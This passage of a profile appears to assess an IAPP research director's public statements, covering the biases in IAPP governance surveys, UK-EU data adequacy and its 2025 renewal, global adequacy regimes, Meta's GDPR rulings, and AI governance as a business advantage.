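| AI Governance Profession Report 2025 | IAPP and Credo AI | 671 | 45 | Spring 2024 |
| Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025 | IAPP | More than 600 | 45 | April to June 2025 |
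| Salary and Jobs Report 2025–26 | IAPP | More than 1,600 | More than 60 | March to April 2025 |
| Digital Risk Index 2025 | IAPP | More than 600 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Digital Risk Index 2026 | IAPP | Nearly 600 | Not stated | 2026 governance survey |

The IAPP sent the 2025 governance survey to its "global membership base" and received 600 responses, less than 1% of its 70,000 members. The low response rate could skew the results, because people who have just built an AI governance programme may be keener than other members to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

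Companies without any privacy or AI governance staff are even less likely to appear. In the AI governance study, only 8% of respondents worked for organisations with fewer than 100 employees, although most businesses are that small. About 65% worked for organisations headquartered in North America and 1% for those based in Africa. The finding that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance therefore applies mainly to larger, mostly Western employers that already have someone in this field. The figures are also old for such a fast-moving subject, as the IAPP collected them about a year before publishing the report in April 2025.

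The IAPP surveys individuals but often reports the results as percentages of organisations. If three employees of one bank responded, the bank could count three times. Respondents also assess programmes they may run themselves. In the *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024), nine in ten respondents were at least somewhat confident in their organisation's privacy programme. Customers or regulators might have been less confident.

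The IAPP also has a commercial interest in some of the answers. Evidence that companies lack qualified staff, or that certificate holders earn more, helps it sell training and exams. The AI governance report quotes an executive at the technology company HCLTech, herself a certificate holder, who says the AIGP "stands out when recruiting new staff". Some of the research is open only to members, and certificate holders can claim continuing education credits for it. Credo AI, which co-published the AI report, also benefits if companies decide they need better governance tools.

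The IAPP has published some findings that do little to help its sales, and there is no sign that it suppresses inconvenient results. For example, its *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* cited an earlier study with the consultancy FTI, in which 33% of respondents named a lack of professional training and certification as a key challenge in AI governance. In the spring 2024 survey, only 13% chose the absence of training or certification. The questions may have differed, so the lower figure does not prove that the shortage eased.

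A survey by another professional body might not be more independent. ISACA, for example, publishes its own State of Privacy survey and also provides training and credentials to its more than 190,000 members. A random sample of companies, including those with no governance staff, would provide better evidence, as would records such as job advertisements and regulators' findings.

The surveys are more useful for the IAPP's usual stated purpose of letting members compare their pay, budgets and teams with those of their peers. A privacy manager at a large American company can learn something from the answers of several hundred people in similar jobs. But when LaLonde called for responses to the 2026 survey, she also said it had an "essential role" in guiding policy. The choice of respondents matters much more for that purpose, because many of the nine in ten who think regulation is helpful have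 jobs that exist because of it.

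## What he has said about data transfers, regulation and AI

On 26 March 2024 Jones was one of the first two witnesses in a House of Lords inquiry into the EU's adequacy decisions for the UK, which were due to expire in June 2025. The transcript, the European Affairs Committee's *Data adequacy and its implications for UK-EU relations* (2024), also contains evidence from Eleonor Duhs, head of data and privacy at the London law firm Bates Wells. She had been the lead lawyer on the GDPR negotiations at the Ministry of Justice.

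Jones appeared as the IAPP's research director, but he said he was giving his "personal views" when a peer asked about the government's data bill. The IAPP calls itself "policy neutral" in the editor's note above its opinion articles, including Casovan's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* (2026).

### Why the UK is an unusual case

Jones described adequacy as a "rather brutal but simple mechanism" that spares companies and public bodies from assessing other countries themselves. He said some companies threatened to leave the EU after Schrems II removed that option for the United States. Some European regulators also preferred or ordered local storage of data, which is hard on small organisations that depend on American email and cloud providers. Lord Stirrup asked how much harm the judgment had done, and neither witness had a figure. Duhs said companies had kept sending data while they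 worked to make the transfers lawful.

Most countries that seek EU approval are moving closer to EU law. The UK started with almost identical rules and might move away from them, so Jones expected the Commission to concentrate on "the delta", the changes in British law between June 2021 and the review. He thought it would look at practice as well as legislation, including whether the regulator was effective and companies complied. He also expected it to worry that onward transfers would make the UK a "back door or sieve" for EU data.

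Duhs thought the similarity put the UK at a legal disadvantage. A judge can easily see where one of two nearly identical laws has become weaker, while it is hard to say whether two very different laws protect people equally well.

Jones saw a different difficulty with national security. He asked what British surveillance law should be equivalent to under the test of essential equivalence. Each EU member state is responsible for its own national security, and safeguards vary widely, "from Hungary to Portugal". In the two Schrems cases, the Court of Justice had explained why American safeguards fell short, but he thought it had not yet described what good ones would look like.

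### The data bill and the risk in court

The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill was then before the Lords. Jones thought the government had designed it to keep EU approval. It would reduce organisations' paperwork and let them drop some compulsory roles, but they could keep following the EU's rules if they preferred. He saw greater threats to EU approval in how committed the UK was to the rule of law and international treaties, and in public authorities' powers to obtain personal data. He knew the subject well but was not independent of it, since the reforms began at DCMS while he was a senior official there.

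Duhs distinguished between the Commission, which she expected to do all it could to renew, and the Court of Justice, which would apply the law more strictly. She saw four risks if someone challenged the UK's status in court:

- Exemptions from data protection rights could be too broad. A legal challenge had forced the Home Office to add safeguards for migrants, but nobody had won the same safeguards for other groups, and a 2023 Act had closed off that kind of challenge.
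- The same Act removed EU fundamental rights from British law, and possibly the Schrems case law with them. The European Convention on Human Rights might not protect personal data as fully.
- Under the bill, ministers approving another country would no longer have to consider whether it had an independent regulator.
- The UK might leave the Convention, and it had not ratified the updated version of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty.

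She also called the Commission's approach to adequacy political. The Commission had recently confirmed its approval of Argentina, although the US State Department had reported serious problems there with judicial independence and official corruption. Jones replied that the process was "not all art; there is some science". The Commission's reviews of 11 jurisdictions ran to more than 350 pages and assessed the protection of transferred data, not each jurisdiction as a whole.

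Jones's distinction is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the Argentine example. People whose data goes abroad may need the courts there to enforce their rights, so weak courts matter even under the narrower test. Duhs's other evidence of political influence was a 2017 Commission paper that lists trade and political relations among its criteria. Those criteria are for choosing which countries to negotiate with, and they don't show that politics affects how the Commission applies the legal test afterwards.

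### Renewal until 2031

The bill fell at the 2024 general election, and the new government introduced its own in October. The European Commission extended the UK decisions by six months to assess the changes. The data minister, Chris Bryant, told the European Affairs Committee (2025) that the Commission had been "a little bit nervous" about judging the UK while a bill was going through Parliament. He called the new version "slightly more accommodating" than the old one.

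On 19 December 2025 the European Commission renewed both decisions, one for general data transfers and one for law enforcement, until 27 December 2031. It will review them after four years, according to its *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025). The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn noted that these remain the only EU adequacy decisions with an expiry date.

Duhs had "no doubt" that the Commission would try to keep data flowing, and she was right. Jones said that adequacy suited both sides and that the bill did not affect the core of essential equivalence, but he did not predict renewal. He was right that the Commission would focus on what had changed in British law. He also said it would judge where the UK was, "not where the UK might be heading", but the Commission postponed its decision because the law was about to change.

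His view that the main threats lay outside the bill was only partly right. In October 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gave its opinion on the draft renewal, and two of its concerns were about matters outside the bill. It wanted the Commission to monitor the 2023 Act on retained EU law, according to Agence Europe's *EDPB finds new UK data protection framework compliant*. It also objected to the reported use of surveillance law to make companies circumvent encryption, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

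But the board also criticised the new data Act because it lets ministers amend the transfer rules by regulation, and because the UK's new test for approving other countries does not mention government access to data, redress or an independent regulator. The board still found British law broadly in line with the GDPR. This supports Jones's narrower claim that the UK would not lose its approval because of the reforms, although the Act that passed differed slightly from the bill he had assessed.

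The renewal can't remove the risks Duhs described, because they concern a court challenge. Her point about independent regulators has become more pressing now that the weaker test is law. The Commission accepted a British assurance that ministers would consider factors missing from the text. The campaign organisation Open Rights Group called this "rather unconvincing" in EDRi's *UK adequacy decision*. A later government could stop considering those factors without going back to Parliament.

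The Commission has extended its general decision to data used for immigration control, which it left out in 2021, according to eucrim's *Commission Renewed Adequacy Decisions for Data Transfers to the UK*. This fits Duhs's account of the safeguards migrants had gained, but it doesn't address her concern about people other than migrants.

Changes on the EU side may now also create a gap between UK and EU data protection law. McGruer pointed out in *Privacy, AI and the need for a coherent global baseline* that the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. Jones had reminded the Lords that the UK also has to approve the EU for data transfers. When Lord Frost asked in May 2025 whether ministers would formally review that approval, Bryant neither committed to a review nor ruled one out.

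### Eighty-four sets of approvals

Jones's broader criticism was that assessing countries one at a time does not scale. The EU had been able to make adequacy decisions since its 1995 data protection directive, and by 2024 it had approved 16 jurisdictions. By his count, 137 countries had national data protection laws. He told the Lords that 84 jurisdictions besides the EU also made such assessments.

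That figure matches research he had published the day before the hearing with Kayla Bushey, then a research fellow at the association. The IAPP's *Global adequacy capabilities* (2024) counts places whose law gives a regulator or government the power to approve other places, even if that power has never been used. Jones told the committee that many had approved nobody. By April 2025 the total had risen to 91, but the published list has only 90 entries, including the EU itself and two for South Korea under different names, so the total is best treated as approximate.

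In the IAPP's *New developments in global adequacy capabilities*, Jones and Bushey later looked at how countries use these powers. Bahrain had approved 83 countries, Botswana 45 and Colombia 43, while Japan had approved only the EU and the UK. India's law instead allows transfers to every country except those the government names, and by March 2025 it had named none. The EU has approved Japan and South Korea, but neighbouring Switzerland has not.

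A list's length may also be a poor measure of how well the places on it were checked. In 2023 a Nigerian court struck out parts of Nigeria's list because it included places without the data protection laws or independent authorities that the country's rules required. Nigeria's new regulator had inherited the list and not corrected it when Jones and Bushey wrote.

One shortcut is to copy the EU's decisions, as Albania, Montenegro and Colombia do. Another is a shared system such as the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, which the UK had joined as an associate. An outside body certifies a company, which can then send data between the participating countries. The European Commission distrusted an earlier Asia-Pacific version enough to bar EU data sent to Japan from being transferred onward under it. Jones told the Lords that the members intended to reform the rules and that it was too early to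 judge the result.

A peer also asked whether joining the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, would affect adequacy. Jones compared trade agreements to pipes and data protection law to taps. A trade agreement can open a market or limit rules that force companies to store data locally, but it never "turns on" the flow of personal data. That takes an adequacy decision or another tool such as a contract. Duhs feared that the UK might be signing up to standards that conflicted with the EU's. Jones thought membership might create some pressure to approve the other members for data transfers, but would not itself count as approval.

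### Meta, consent and deleted data

In early 2023 the Irish regulator ruled against Meta for building consent to targeted advertising into its terms and conditions. Jones told AdExchanger that it was premature to conclude that companies would always need separate consent for personalised advertising. He thought the regulators had criticised Meta for a lack of transparency but had not ruled out using a contract as the legal basis. He expected the question to go through the courts and several appeals, and warned that many users refuse consent when asked.

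Jones read the ruling too narrowly. The Irish regulator had found that Meta could not rely on its contract with users for behavioural advertising. That July, in a German competition case, the Court of Justice also rejected Meta's argument that its legitimate interest in personalised advertising justified the data use in question without consent. By November Meta was asking European users either to consent or to pay for a version without advertisements. Jones had said that consent might become the only option, but his answer implied that companies had more time to prepare than they did.

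In a second decision, in May 2023, the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States and ordered it to stop within five months. In a signed comment, Jones called Meta and the United States "canaries in the coalmine", because thousands of other organisations relied on similar transfers. He asked how businesses could operate without a lawful way to send data to the United States, and how they could delete or bring back data already there. He also asked whether the same reasoning would apply to the more than 150 other countries without EU approval.

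In *Privacy Experts React to Meta's 1.2 Billion Euro Data Transfer Fine*, Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, found the decision unsurprising after Schrems II, while Jones stressed its effect on other companies. He told Digiday, in *EU regulators fine Meta $1.3 billion*, that the advertising technology industry would be "feeling the chills". The new EU-US framework arrived that July, before Meta's deadline, and eased the immediate problem. It did not cover transfers to other countries, so his third question remains open.

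In the AdExchanger interview, Jones also said he was "very cynical" about any organisation that claimed to comply fully with any law. Duhs made a similar point to the Lords, describing someone at a conference whose T-shirt read "Only God is GDPR compliant". She blamed the law, which by one count requires 82 balancing tests, while Jones put more weight on the companies, whose use of data had become so complicated that they struggled even to describe it.

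Jones gave deletion as an example. A customer might ask a company to erase her data after the company has used it to train an algorithm. Jones asked whether machines could "really unlearn everything they've learned" and said few systems had been built to do so. The company can delete her record from a database, but a trained model contains no separate record to delete. Retraining the model without her data is reliable but can be very expensive, and cheaper methods that adjust the existing model may leave traces of the data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that regulators could, in some cases of unlawful training, order a company to erase the whole model, which gives companies a reason to find ways to delete data selectively.

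### AI governance as a business advantage

Jones said little about AI to the Lords. When a peer asked whether data protection would fade away, he answered that people care about it when they see it as a matter of trust, and that some leave companies after a data breach. Duhs said her firm was seeing companies use AI to hire and fire gig workers, and she called opaque decisions by machines "extremely dangerous".

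Later that year he and Kanthasamy wrote in the IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2024* that organisations would probably underestimate how complex the governance of new technology needed to be. They expected that companies would have to revise their approach repeatedly, sometimes substantially.

His clearest signed statement on AI is the foreword he wrote with Evi Fuelle of Credo AI for the IAPP's 2025 report on the AI governance profession. They argued that governance is "not just a compliance exercise", because a company that knows its systems are safe and accountable can adopt AI faster and win more business. They predicted that AI governance would become a "strategic differentiator" in 2025, and that the first penalties under AI laws would push companies to take it seriously.

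The foreword offers little evidence for the commercial argument. Jones and Fuelle wrote that designing products for privacy and security had "always" let businesses move faster, but a safety review can also delay or stop a product. Their timetable for regulation was probably also too quick. In December 2026 Casovan wrote that the compliance deadline for the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems was still approaching, although the rules were already starting to shape how companies built and managed AI.

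Jones and Fuelle did not say whether the EU AI Act was a good law or whether other countries should copy it, which is consistent with the IAPP's policy neutrality.
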